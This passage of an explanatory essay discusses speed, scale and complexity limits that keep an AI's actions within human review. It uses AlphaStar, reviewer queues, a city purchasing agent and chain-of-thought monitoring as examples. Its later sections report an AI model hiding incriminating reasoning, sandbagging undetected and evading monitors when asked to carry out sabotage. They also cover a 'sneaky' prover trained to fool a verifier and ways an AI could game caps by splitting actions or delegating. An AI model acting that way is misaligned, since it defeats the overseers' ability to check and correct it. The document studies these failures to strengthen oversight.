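Speed also depends on the hardware. In late 2024 the chip company Cerebras reported speeds of over 2,000 tokens a second for a mid-sized model. An engineer who commented on the essay estimated that circuits dedicated to one model could run about a million times as fast as a brain but would take a huge amount of silicon. The essay's author replied that this was quite speculative. With only a cap on total computation, a city could not tell whether it had one very fast thinker or thousands of copies running at ordinary speed. The copies' joint activity needs its own limit.

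This matters for the cap that Aguirre proposed in March 2025. He would limit inference, which is the running of a finished model, to 10^20 FLOP per second. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as one multiplication. He defines the rate as follows:

inference compute rate = computation used to produce the next output / time between outputs

The computation in this formula includes any that could have changed the output, such as the work of a second AI that the first one consulted, so an AI could not evade the cap by delegating to another. The total excludes computation done before a person significantly changed the input, so a company might try to evade the cap by having an employee edit the work partway through.

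Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP per second is far above human speed. By his rough conversion, 10^18 FLOP per second corresponds to about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, so the cap would allow about 100,000. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, as *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* assumes, the cap allows the equivalent of 100,000 brains. The cap is meant to prevent a runaway superintelligence, and Aguirre does not claim that officials could keep up with a system running just below it.

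A city could adopt his definition with a much lower number, but it would have to keep lowering that number. Aguirre cites a study which found that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the city's AI, a cap left unchanged for five years would allow about 98 times (2.5^5) as much effective thought. To keep the limit equally strict, the city would have to cut the cap by 60% every year. Aguirre accepts that a computation limit would not be useful for long at that rate, and he would let an international agency lower the cap as algorithms improved. The agency would first have to learn of each improvement, and companies often keep theirs secret.

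In his post *Slowed ASI*, Lester Leong proposes using hardware that is slow by nature, to avoid the need for enforcement. He treats total intelligence as the product of the quality of thought, its speed and the number of agents. If so, a designer could raise the quality and lower the speed by at least as much, and people could then check a very capable mind at their own pace. Leong imagines a plant that takes 30 or 40 years to produce a theory as good as Einstein's relativity. Besides DNA computers, he suggests machines that compute with enzymes, membranes or oscillating chemical reactions.

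Slow chemical steps don't guarantee slow thought, however, because each step can act on many molecules at once. When Leonard Adleman ran the first DNA computation in 1994, he needed about a week in the laboratory to find a route through seven points, but some 10^14 molecules could react simultaneously during one step. Better algorithms would also weaken this kind of limit. The discussion below Leong's post includes the suggestion that some future design might match GPT-4, a leading language model of 2023, on computers from the 1980s.

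Leong also expects that developers might have to train the AI on fast computers before moving it to the slow ones. A fast version would then already exist, and the speed limit would depend on everyone deleting it. A commenter points out that even without a leftover copy, the AI could eventually write a version of itself for ordinary machines. The commenter still thinks slow hardware would be a large obstacle to an AI that tried to take over. That seems fair, since rewriting itself would take time and might leave traces.

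### More thought for each action

A cap on how often the AI can act avoids most of these measurement problems, but a tighter cap gives the AI more time to think before each action. In human terms, that time is the speed ratio multiplied by the gap between actions. At a speed ratio of 1,000, a one-minute gap gives the AI the equivalent of about 17 hours. If the city tightened the cap to one action a day, the AI would have the equivalent of 1,000 days, or about two years and nine months, to prepare each one.

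Capping computing speed as well as actions restricts an AI less than it seems to, because the AI can keep reasoning between actions. Suppose the city limited its AI to 10^18 FLOP per second, a hundredth of Aguirre's limit, and one action a week. A week has 604,800 seconds, so the AI could use about 6 × 10^23 FLOP on a single decision. At 10^12 FLOP per token, the top of the range in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, and with perfectly efficient chips, that is about 600 billion tokens of reasoning. An official reading without sleep would need well over a thousand years to get through it.

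An action cap still gives people time to react. If the AI retimes one junction and queues form, officials can restore the old timing before the AI changes the next junction. They do not need to understand why the AI chose the new timing. The cap helps with any harm that appears before the AI's next action and that people can reverse.

A speed limit may not enable a city's officials to judge an AI's plan. In correspondence chess, a player may have several days for each move. An amateur playing a strong program this way sees every move and has time to think, but still loses, and often can't say afterwards which move decided the game. The officials could be in a similar position if the AI used its spare time to find a sequence of harmless-looking changes that together did something they would have refused.

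How much the extra thought helps the AI depends on what it needs to know. More thinking can't tell it exactly how drivers will respond to a new one-way street, because that requires observing the traffic. The AI has to make a prediction and wait, and officials can check the prediction against the traffic counts as easily as it can. Extra thought helps most when success depends on convincing the reviewers. An AI with 16.7 hours to prepare a one-page justification could write hundreds of versions and choose the one it expected a tired official to approve.

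A computing budget for each action would deal with this better than a budget for each second, because it would not grow while the AI waited. Alongside his rate cap, Aguirre proposes a similar limit of 10^27 FLOP on all the computation that goes into an output, including the model's training. A city would need a far lower limit that counted only the computation done for that decision. The city could also switch the AI off during the review window. Under either rule, someone with access to the hardware would need to confirm that no copy was running elsewhere.

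### Averages and bursts

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had to decide how fast to let AlphaStar act when it built the program to play the video game StarCraft II. Two players gather resources, build armies and fight without taking turns, so giving more commands per minute is an advantage. Some earlier programs had issued tens of thousands a minute. DeepMind wanted to show that AlphaStar could win by playing well rather than by acting faster, so it limited the program's speed.

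In December 2018 AlphaStar beat two professional players, TLO and MaNa, five games to none each. DeepMind said that superhuman speed had not decided the games. Mein-MMO's *Google’s AI defeats professionals in Starcraft 2, but it has cheated* reports that AlphaStar averaged 280 actions a minute, and Scientific American reports that professionals make more than 300.

Korzekwa (2019) went through recordings of the games and showed in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* that the averages were misleading. In its second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions a minute and MaNa averaged 270. AlphaStar used few actions in quiet periods and many when they could win the game. MaNa's peak rate over five seconds was also higher, at 615 a minute against AlphaStar's 495, but he reached it early in the game by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building,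 mostly without giving new orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, where it moved and aimed individual units with commands that had to be precisely timed.

Korzekwa then examined 15 games between professionals. Their peak rates in combat, measured over five seconds, were mostly between 200 and 350 actions a minute. After discounting empty clicks and routine orders, he could not say with confidence that anyone had exceeded 400–450. AlphaStar went above 500 in combat six times, with perfect accuracy. Korzekwa concluded that it probably won through speed, although he judged by eye what counted as combat and did not consider himself an expert on the game.

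Another critic, Aleksi Pietikäinen, reported much higher figures. A summary of his analysis in *Did AlphaStar just click faster* gives over 1,000 actions a minute for five-second periods and over 1,500 for fractions of a second. Boing Boing reported his guess that AlphaStar had picked up needless clicking from the recordings of human games used to train it, and that DeepMind had loosened the cap to compensate.

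AlphaStar did have limits on bursts, but they were loose. DeepMind explained after the criticism that it had allowed 600 actions a minute over five seconds, 400 over fifteen and 320 over thirty, which works out to 50, 100 and 160 actions. AlphaStar could take 50 actions in the five seconds that decided a battle and still have 110 for the next 25 seconds. Pietikäinen's five-second figure is higher than this rule should have allowed, so he and DeepMind were probably counting different things as actions.

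Later in 2019, DeepMind tested a version of AlphaStar against the public under a tighter limit. It could take at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five-second window, according to Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. This is equivalent to 264 a minute, less than half the earlier allowance and within the range that Korzekwa found for professionals in combat. A separate monitoring layer between AlphaStar and the game enforced the limit, so the limit did not depend on anything the program had learned. AlphaStar still finished above 99.8% of ranked human players.

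Counting actions remained difficult. Korzekwa looked at games that players believed they had played against the new version, and found peaks of up to 380 actions a minute by the game's own count. Vinyals and colleagues warn that converting between that count and theirs is not simple, and that a computer can place different commands more precisely than a person. A city would have the same trouble if one "action" could be either a new parking sign or a new bus network, because an AI could comply with the cap by putting more into each action. The city would have to define an action as the smallest change that someone could approve or refuse separately.

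Vinyals and colleagues found that a much tighter cap made AlphaStar weaker, but so did a looser one. They suggest that with the looser cap, the program may have practised fast manoeuvres more and varied strategies less. This happened during training, so a city that slows down a finished AI should not expect it to improve.

The length of the window matters as much as the number of actions. If a city allowed 14,400 actions a month, the average would be 90 an hour over 160 working hours, but the AI could comply by making all 14,400 changes on the last Friday afternoon. The window should be no longer than the time people need to notice a problem and stop the AI, so that the cap also limits how much can go wrong before they act. The city should measure that time in drills, since an estimate may be badly wrong. Knight Capital's staff took about 45 minutes to stop their faulty trading software in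 2012, even though they had an obvious reason to hurry.

The limit also has to apply to the previous 60 minutes at every moment. If the count restarts on the hour instead, an AI allowed 90 changes an hour could make 90 at 10:59 and another 90 at 11:00. A rolling limit still permits all 90 changes within a single minute, so the city may want a second limit over a shorter period. How the AI should space its actions within those limits, and where it should pause, depends on how people follow events.

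### What delay does to a capable system

*AI Alignment via Slow Substrates* describes a small test of slowed AI that Leong ran in 2024. He used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that was already old then and is far weaker than current ones. It played StarCraft II through software that summarized the state of the game in text. The model read a summary, reasoned about the position and returned a list of commands, which the game carried out in order while the model prepared its next reply.

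The model took 6.153 seconds on average to reply. Leong added delays in multiples of that time, up to about 31 extra seconds per reply, while the game kept running. The model played ten games at each setting against the game's easiest built-in opponent, which follows fixed rules.

| Added delay | 0% | 100% | 200% | 300% | 400% | 500% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins out of ten | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

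The model coped with small delays, partly because it had a list of commands to carry out, but its results collapsed as the delays grew. The exact shape of the decline is uncertain with so few games, since two wins out of ten are compatible with a true win rate from about 3% to 56%. But the drop from ten wins to none is too large to be luck. The built-in player had little advantage besides speed, so delay alone can make a more capable system lose to a much simpler one when events continue during the delay.

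Leong says the model kept making correct decisions and lost because they came too late. His own example casts some doubt on this. Almost 14 minutes into a game it went on to lose, the model had 12,120 units of unspent resources and an army made up of 32 workers, and its next orders included four more workers. A commenter on the post also calls the decline "partially illusory", because nobody had trained the model to play at those speeds. A player who knows it will be slow can choose a strategy that needs fewer quick reactions.

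The experiment did not test whether people could supervise a slowed AI. The built-in player was an opponent trying to destroy the model's bases. It did not read the model's plans, check them for mistakes or decide whether to approve them, and it would have won the same way without knowing what the model was thinking. The model also had no reason to mislead it. Officials reviewing a building permit, by contrast, have to judge whether the permit is a good idea, and they could get that wrong even with plenty of time.

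The delays in Leong's test also differ from an action cap. He held back finished replies, so the model did no extra thinking while it waited. A city AI with a speed ratio of 1,000 could use that time to think. Leong rejects the claim that people can control a superintelligence just by running it on slower computers. He hopes that slowing an AI will let weaker systems supervise it, but he left testing that idea for later work.

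### How many actions people can review

A city can set an action cap as factories set robot speeds, by starting from what people can do, which here means how many proposals its staff can review. If each action needs a review by one person, the work arriving each hour has to stay below the work that the reviewers can do:

actions per hour × minutes per review / 60 < number of reviewers

Suppose the city has 30 reviewers and a proper review takes 20 minutes. Each reviewer can handle three actions an hour, so the city can allow at most 30 × 3 = 90 actions an hour. It should set the limit some way below that, because at 90 every reviewer must be busy all the time. If proposals arrive late or reviews run long, nobody has spare time to clear the backlog.

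Queueing theory shows how quickly the waits grow near the ceiling. In the simplest standard model, proposals arrive at random, the length of reviews varies widely around an average, and one reviewer takes them in order. If the load is the share of time that the reviewer is busy, then:

average wait = average review time × load / (1 − load)

With 20-minute reviews and a load of 50%, a proposal waits an average of 20 minutes for review. At 90% it waits 20 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 180 minutes, and at 99% it waits 33 hours. Raising the load from 50% to 90% gives the reviewer less than twice as much work but makes proposals wait nine times as long.

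Sharing the work helps a great deal. The table applies the same model to 30 reviewers who together receive 81 proposals an hour, a load of 90% in every row.

| How the 30 reviewers are organised | Average wait |
|---|---|
| One shared queue | About 3 minutes |
| Three departments of ten, each with its own queue | About 13 minutes |
| Thirty separate desks | 180 minutes |

A single queue is efficient because a proposal waits only when all 30 reviewers are busy, but it works only if any reviewer can handle any proposal. An engineer who understands traffic signals may know nothing about purchasing. A city whose AI works across many specialisms will be closer to the bottom of the table than the top, and it needs a separate cap for each group of reviewers. Otherwise the AI could stay within the overall limit and still send 81 purchasing proposals an hour to ten people who can review only 30.

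The model assumes that proposals arrive independently, but the AI controls when it submits them. If it spaced them evenly, waits would be shorter than the formula predicts. If it submitted 300 at four o'clock, 30 reviewers would need 200 minutes and wouldn't finish until twenty past seven. They would be tempted to hurry, which is another reason to limit bursts.

Reviewers also can't concentrate for a whole shift. If each manages five hours of careful review in an eight-hour shift, 30 people can review 30 × 5 × 3 = 450 actions a day, or about 56 an hour, rather than the 90 first calculated from the formula. Sick leave and training would reduce this further. The city could allow more actions if it reviewed only the consequential ones. If one in ten were consequential, a ceiling of 90 reviews an hour would allow 900 actions an hour. But somebody other than the AI would have to decide which actions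 are consequential, which also takes time.

The least reliable number in the formula is the length of a review. Reviewers who fall behind may start to approve proposals after two minutes instead of twenty. If the city then recalculated the cap from its records, the formula would allow 900 actions an hour instead of 90, and the rubber-stamping would look like higher productivity. The formula has to use the time people need to understand a proposal well enough to catch a bad one, which the city can find out only by testing reviewers.

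Unlike a cap on computation, this cap depends on how many proposals the reviewers can handle, not on how fast the AI thinks. It stays the same if a new model runs ten times as fast or uses a better algorithm. A more capable model may still lower the cap by making more intricate proposals, which take longer to review. If a review takes 40 minutes instead of 20, the cap falls from 90 actions an hour to 45, and the city would have to slow its AI down.

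## Setting limits on scale and complexity

A speed limit on each copy of an AI achieves very little if the AI can run more copies. A clerk could follow one copy that acts once a minute, but ten thousand such copies take about 167 actions a second without any of them breaking its limit. A cap on the AI's total actions across the city, such as the one derived from how many proposals its staff can review, closes that gap but doesn't account for the size of each action. Ninety orders an hour would count the same whether they were for boxes of paper or bridges.

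### What a scale limit counts

A scale limit can cap several quantities, and an AI could stay under any one of them and still do a lot of damage.

| Quantity | What a cap prevents | What can still go wrong under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Copies running at once | A sudden multiplication of effort | One copy places one enormous order |
| Actions in progress at once | More open changes than staff can keep track of | A few of the open changes are very large |
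| Money moved | Large financial losses | A wrongly refused permit moves no money |
| People affected | Wide harm from cheap actions, such as messages | One family loses its home |
| Share of a market or institution | Dependence on one supplier, or on the AI itself | A small share of a huge market is still a lot of money |

The last row matters partly because copies of one model tend to make the same mistake. If one human buyer in fifty misreads a new tax clause, about two in a department of 100 will, and their colleagues may notice because they read it differently. If one of 100 copies of a model misreads the clause, the other 99 may well misread it too. A city could therefore cap the AI's share of a department's decisions even if the AI is better than the staff on average. It could then compare the AI's decisions with those made by people.

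The counts have to cover all copies together, including any other agents the AI hires or starts. The city needs one ledger, outside the AI's control, in which every copy must reserve money before it orders anything. Checking the balance is not enough, because if 100 copies see $5,000 left at the same moment, they can spend $500,000 between them. The ledger also has to be able to block an order, which Knight Capital's $2 million account limit couldn't do.

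Totals over long periods also matter, because small steps can add up to a change that nobody approved. Before the vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, Anthropic had its AI run one in its own office. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how the agent repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. No single sale would have worried anyone, but the machine had lost money by the end of the month. Small steps can also compound. An AI that raised a fee by 1% a week would have raised it by 68% after a year (1.01^52 ≈ 1.68), while each week's reviewer would have seen a 1% change. It helps to measure each change against the last level that people deliberately approved, rather than the previous week's.

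Some existing laws address attempts to stay under a threshold by splitting up an activity or spreading it across several parties. European Union procurement law forbids public bodies from splitting a contract just to keep it below the value at which tendering rules apply. In Britain, an investor whose holding reaches 30% of a listed company's votes generally has to offer to buy the remaining shares. The rule adds together the holdings of people who act in concert, as copies of one AI do to an extreme degree.

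A city's ledger records only that city's orders, though. If forty cities use the same model for purchasing, each city's orders could be modest while together they buy most of the region's concrete. Only the company that runs the model, or a regulator with access to the company's records, could add up those orders.

### Simple actions and simple accounts

An AI could stay within every limit on speed and scale and still act in ways that nobody can trace. Suppose it rearranges forty supply contracts whose prices and delivery dates all depend on one another, then writes a clear page explaining that the new arrangement saves 6%. Officials who approve the change are still trusting the AI's summary, because the arrangement is too complex for them to work out what will happen if one supplier delivers late. If the AI had replaced one contract with a cheaper one for the same goods, they could have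 followed the change without a summary.

A complexity limit therefore has to apply to the action. It can start with the number of steps, because possible interactions grow much faster than steps do. A plan with *n* steps has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of steps that might affect each other, so three steps have 3 pairs and twenty have 190. If each step can succeed or fail, three steps have 8 possible outcomes and twenty have over a million. Not every pair interacts, so a city should also count the pairs that do. It can find them by cancelling one step on paper and seeing which others no longer make sense.

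An AI could get around a limit on steps by calling "adopt the new schedule" one step, so the city should count steps as it counts actions, by the smallest change that someone could approve or refuse separately. The city should also count conditions, since a contract with ten independent either-or clauses amounts to 1,024 possible contracts.

### Showing the goal early

A short plan may still leave people unsure what it is for until it is finished. Roboticists have studied this problem in robots that work beside people. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separated two properties that are easy to confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. For a robot hand that starts at *S*, has reached *Q*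 and is heading for the goal *G*, with ξ standing for a path:

predictable: I_P(*G*) = ξ(*S*→*G*)

legible: I_L(ξ(*S*→*Q*)) = *G*

I_P is the observer's inference from a goal to a whole path, and I_L is the observer's inference from the part of the path seen so far to a goal. The sooner the observer correctly infers the goal *G*, the more legible the motion is.

In the standard example, a robot reaches for one of two objects that stand close together. The direct path is the predictable one, but for much of the way it could lead to either object. A legible path first swings out to the side, away from the other object, which shows the goal early but makes the path longer.

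Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, model the observer as someone who expects efficient movement and judges each goal by how much of a detour the path would be if that were the goal:

P(*G* | path so far) ∝ P(*G*) × exp(−[*C* + V_G(*Q*) − V_G(*S*)])

*C* is the cost of the path so far. V_G(*Q*) is the lowest possible cost of reaching *G* from the current point, and V_G(*S*) is the lowest possible cost of reaching it from the start. The expression in square brackets is the detour.

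For example, suppose two objects are 10 centimetres apart and 40 centimetres in front of the hand, and each centimetre of travel carries a penalty of one unit. A quarter of the way along the direct path to the right-hand object, the model gives that object a probability of 60%. If the hand instead moves diagonally so that it is directly in front of the object by the same distance forward, the probability is 84%. Going straight ahead from there makes the whole path less than a centimetre longer than the direct one. To score a whole path, Dragan and Srinivasa average this probability over time, giving the most weight to the early moments.

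When Dragan and Srinivasa tested the paths on 432 people recruited online, those who saw the legible paths tended to identify the goal sooner. A score that combined speed and correctness averaged 6.75 for the legible paths and 5.73 for the predictable ones, against 2.5 for random guessing. The effect was real but small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in scores. They also found that if a path is exaggerated too much, people start to think the robot is malfunctioning or doing something else, so the planner has to keep the path within a "trust region" around what they expect.

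A purchasing AI that plans to replace a city's concrete supplier could publish a call for bids before it reduces its regular orders. If it reduced the orders first, officials might think it was saving money or closing a depot. Announcing the change early may have a drawback, because it gives the current supplier time to react.

The comparison is limited because the robot's observers knew it was reaching for one of a few visible objects, whereas nobody can list everything a purchasing AI might be trying to achieve. Even a robot's motion becomes less legible as the number of possible targets grows. When several objects stand side by side, the most legible path to the middle one is the direct path, since curving to either side would suggest a neighbouring object. A city can make its AI's conduct easier to read by allowing it fewer purposes.

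Observers also see only part of what happens. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, point out that earlier methods assumed an all-seeing observer, while real people watch from one position. A resident who sees only a street notice needs different cues from an auditor who sees the accounts. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, extended the same mathematics to deception, since a planner that can calculate which path reveals its goal can also calculate which path suggests the wrong one.

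### Checkable answers and readable reasoning

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) describes an attempt by OpenAI researchers to train a language model to write text that people could check. The researchers first rewarded a model only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answers were right. According to OpenAI, people given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

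Kirchner and colleagues trained two models against each other in rounds. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger one, the prover, then wrote solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier rated as correct. In the "sneaky" role, it was rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier rated as correct. The verifier trained on these solutions in the next round, which made it harder to fool.

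By the end of training, the helpful prover solved substantially more problems than the model had before training, and people could judge its solutions about as well as the earlier model's. However, it remained less accurate than the version trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch during training, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

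The experiment covered one set of fairly easy problems with known answers, and its models are now old. Kirchner and colleagues' definition of a checkable system still gives a city a useful standard. It requires completeness, meaning that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them, and soundness, meaning that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover that is trying to fool it. A purchasing office that approves good proposals has shown only completeness. Testing its soundness requires sending it bad proposals written to look good.

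Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had made the tax larger than necessary by requiring the model to think and explain in the same text. Kim and Lee (2026) separate the two jobs in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. One model learns to solve problems, and a second "translator" model turns its finished solutions into a form that is easy to check. This makes sense in mathematics, where a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found. A translator could also show that forty entangled contracts met a stated requirement, such as staying within the budget, but the contracts would be as hard to manage as before, and officials would still struggle to trace what happened when one supplier failed.

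Another approach is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts, known as its chain of thought. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a mid-2025 paper that called this a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents. In early tests across 24 environments, OpenAI found that monitoring a model's reasoning was far more effective than monitoring its outputs alone. It also found that reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their chains of thought, which would make it hard for them to leave out anything incriminating.

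That second result did not last. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast reports control scores of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. Monitorability fell at most output lengths, according to the system card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. In tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage.

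These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that Astra hides things in ordinary work. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning concealed in innocent-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. But taking reassurance from these results means relying on the model's good record as its reasoning becomes harder to check, and OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

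Rewarding a city's AI for clear, reassuring reasoning might make this problem worse. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training pressure on the chain of thought could encourage a model to hide its intentions. Officials should read the reasoning when they have it, but they should also limit the AI's actions in ways that would protect the city even if the reasoning were missing or false.

### Actions with no simple version

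Some good actions are unavoidably complex. A grid operator with 100 power stations, each on or off in every hour of the day, has 2^2,400 possible schedules, a number with 723 digits. The best schedule may have no simple explanation. A drug may work through a chain of reactions that nobody fully understands. A strict complexity limit would rule out both the schedule and the drug, and the lost benefits could be large.

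The usual reply is that a result can be much easier to check than to find. Someone looking for the factors of 8,633 may have to try two dozen primes, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633 with one multiplication. Similarly, the operator can check that a schedule meets demand in each of the 24 hours and that no line carries too much power, without understanding why an AI chose it. The operator's own engineers can write a simple program to do that. Drug trials also test results without requiring an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it worked.

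The reply holds only where there is an agreed test, and many decisions don't have one. Kirchner and colleagues could train their verifier because every problem had a known answer. There is no such answer for the best bus network, because residents disagree about what they want from it. The checker also has to be capable enough. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the prover's solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues add that people can't always put good reasons into words, as when they recognise a face.

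The hardest thing to check is whether a plan has harmful side effects, because no single fact can prove that it has none. A schedule could pass every test on the operator's list and still leave half the power stations dependent on one gas pipeline, if nobody had thought to test for that. Drug trials have the same weakness. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, or a thousand cases among a million users.

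A city could allow an exception to its complexity limit when someone independent of the AI can test the result, the first use is small, and people can return to the old arrangement. A grid schedule would often qualify, since the operator can test tomorrow's schedule today and keep a conventional one ready. A new drug would qualify only in stages, because a patient can stop taking it but can't always undo its effects. A redesign of all the city's purchasing wouldn't qualify, and the AI would have to break it into parts that people could understand.

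### A purchasing agent's limits in numbers

An imaginary city spends $120 million a year through a purchasing agent, or $480,000 on each of 250 working days. Its ten reviewers can each read carefully for five hours a day. The city could set the following limits.

| Limit | Applies to | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Proposals | 15 in any 60 minutes and 100 in any 24 hours |
| Speed | Review window | 2 working days, or 10 for a consequential order |
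| Scale | Copies | 5 at once, including any agents they start |
| Scale | Open proposals | 250 announced but not yet in effect |
| Scale | Money | $500,000 per order, $600,000 in any 24 hours, $11 million in any 30 days, $120 million in any 12 months |
| Scale | People affected | 2,000 by one order and 10,000 in any 30 days |
| Scale | A supplier's share of spending on one category of goods | 5 percentage points above the share the council last approved, over any 12 months |
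| Complexity | Steps in a proposal | 3, with at most 2 links between them, all in one category of goods |
| Complexity | Chains of proposals | 4 that rely on one another, after which a person reviews the whole chain; none may rely on a proposal still in its review window |

An order is consequential if it exceeds $50,000, goes to a new supplier, or would cost more than 5% of its price to cancel. A named official has to approve a consequential order before it takes effect. A reviewer also reads all the remaining orders, but each goes ahead after two days unless someone stops it.

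The speed limits are based on how much time the reviewers have. If five of the day's 100 proposals are consequential and take an hour each, and the other 95 take 20 minutes each, reviewing them takes about 37 of the 50 available hours. That leaves some room for illness and difficult cases, although the city would still have to test whether the reviewers understood what they read. The limit on open proposals is based on the review windows. In a normal week, 240 proposals are waiting (95 × 2 + 5 × 10). If a backlog pushes the number to 250, the agent has to stop submitting more until people catch up.

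The other numbers are judgments about how much harm the city could absorb. The money limits tighten over longer periods, so the agent can spend heavily for a day but not for a whole month. The limit on people means a new caterer for 30,000 schoolchildren has to start with some of the schools and take about three months to reach the rest. The limit of one category of goods rules out the overnight plan in which cheaper concrete led to a permit, a bus lane and new traffic signals.

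The purchasing office runs the ledger on a server that the agent can read but not change. If the agent loses contact with the ledger, it can't order anything. For a burst water main, the agent can skip the review window and spend up to $20,000 on repairs from a list that people have approved in advance. This spending counts towards the ledger's totals.

Suppose the agent finds a new concrete supplier that charges 8% less. The city spends $6 million a year on concrete, and the new supplier's approved share is zero, so the agent can give it at most 5% of that spending, or $300,000, in twelve months. The first order, for $45,000, waits ten working days for an official's approval because the supplier is new. Five more orders of the same size bring the total to $270,000, and the ledger blocks a seventh because it would bring the total to $315,000. The ledger counts all orders together, even if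 the agent splits one into ten of $4,500 or passes it to another copy. The agent has to ask the council for a larger share, and the council can look at the concrete from six deliveries before it decides.

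## Testing whether people can follow what they see

Limits on an AI's speed, scale and complexity give people a chance to follow what it is doing, but they don't ensure that anyone does. In the city's purchasing office, each proposal may be short and each reviewer may have twenty minutes to read it, but a reviewer could spend that time on the phone and approve the proposal unread. The city has to test separately whether reviewers understand what the AI is doing.

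### Approval that requires understanding

In a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested a preliminary idea for a rule that would require people to understand what they approve. He worries that people could hand over decisions to AI even if AI systems never disobey them. If AI becomes better than people at nearly every job, companies run by AI could operate much faster than those run by people, giving people strong economic reasons to let AI decide. The same could happen in armies and governments.

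Schulman's rule requires an AI to ask a person for approval before taking any consequential action. His examples are a transaction above a certain value and a decision that seriously affects someone, such as firing them. Approval counts only if the person understands the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks. The AI may first have to teach the person the background, and perhaps quiz them on it. Schulman calls the rule a "leash", but he admits that the word is slightly wrong because the AI would enforce the rule on itself after people had chosen it and built it into the model.

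He thinks developers could start now, since the rule seems difficult but feasible with current methods. An assistant that asks before it spends money or gives a password to another website also protects its user from fraud. But he also calls the idea "deeply flawed", partly because he expects pressure to abandon or misuse it.

Suppose the city's AI proposes buying all the city's concrete from one supplier instead of two. It would explain to an official how suppliers set prices, what the city would save, and what would happen if that supplier's plant closed. It might then ask how long the city could keep repairing roads during a closure. If the official couldn't answer, the AI would have to explain again or drop the plan.

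The main weakness of this approach is that the AI chooses what the official learns, writes the questions and marks the answers. If it leaves out that the supplier's quarry permit expires in the spring, the official can score ten out of ten and still approve a bad contract. The quiz measures only how well the official learned the lesson, which may be incomplete. This can happen even if the AI is honest, because it can't teach a risk it has overlooked. And if its training rewarded it for getting approvals, it might learn to teach whatever produced them.

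The city can reduce the problem by having the AI teach while someone else writes the questions, using documents the AI did not select. The official could also call the supplier that stood to lose the contract, which would have a strong reason to mention the quarry permit. Someone other than the AI would also have to decide which actions are consequential. All this takes time from people who know about concrete, and a review that takes twenty minutes could easily take a whole morning.

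### What reviewers do with advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

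The AI was simulated and wrong unusually often, so these percentages don't carry over directly to a hospital or a purchasing office. But the pattern appears in other studies. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong advice made people less accurate than they were without advice. The same review reports that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to check, which is a reason to limit complexity as well as speed. In a study cited in *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases.

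Explanations don't reliably solve this. Some studies suggest that people take the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence without examining its content. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which are ways of making people think before they accept advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Some participants had no AI. Others immediately saw a simulated AI's suggestion with an explanation, and some of them were also told when the AI was unsure. The remaining groups had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice before seeing it and then decide whether to change their answer.

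The three forcing designs reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions compared with the simple explanations, but did not eliminate it. Participants rated the designs that helped most the worst, so a city shouldn't choose its review software by asking staff which version they like. The designs also helped people who enjoy mental effort more than those who don't. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that too much friction can overload people and make them perform worse. The purchasing office could start by having reviewers write down which bid they would choose before they see the AI's choice.

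### How often users of AI agents say yes

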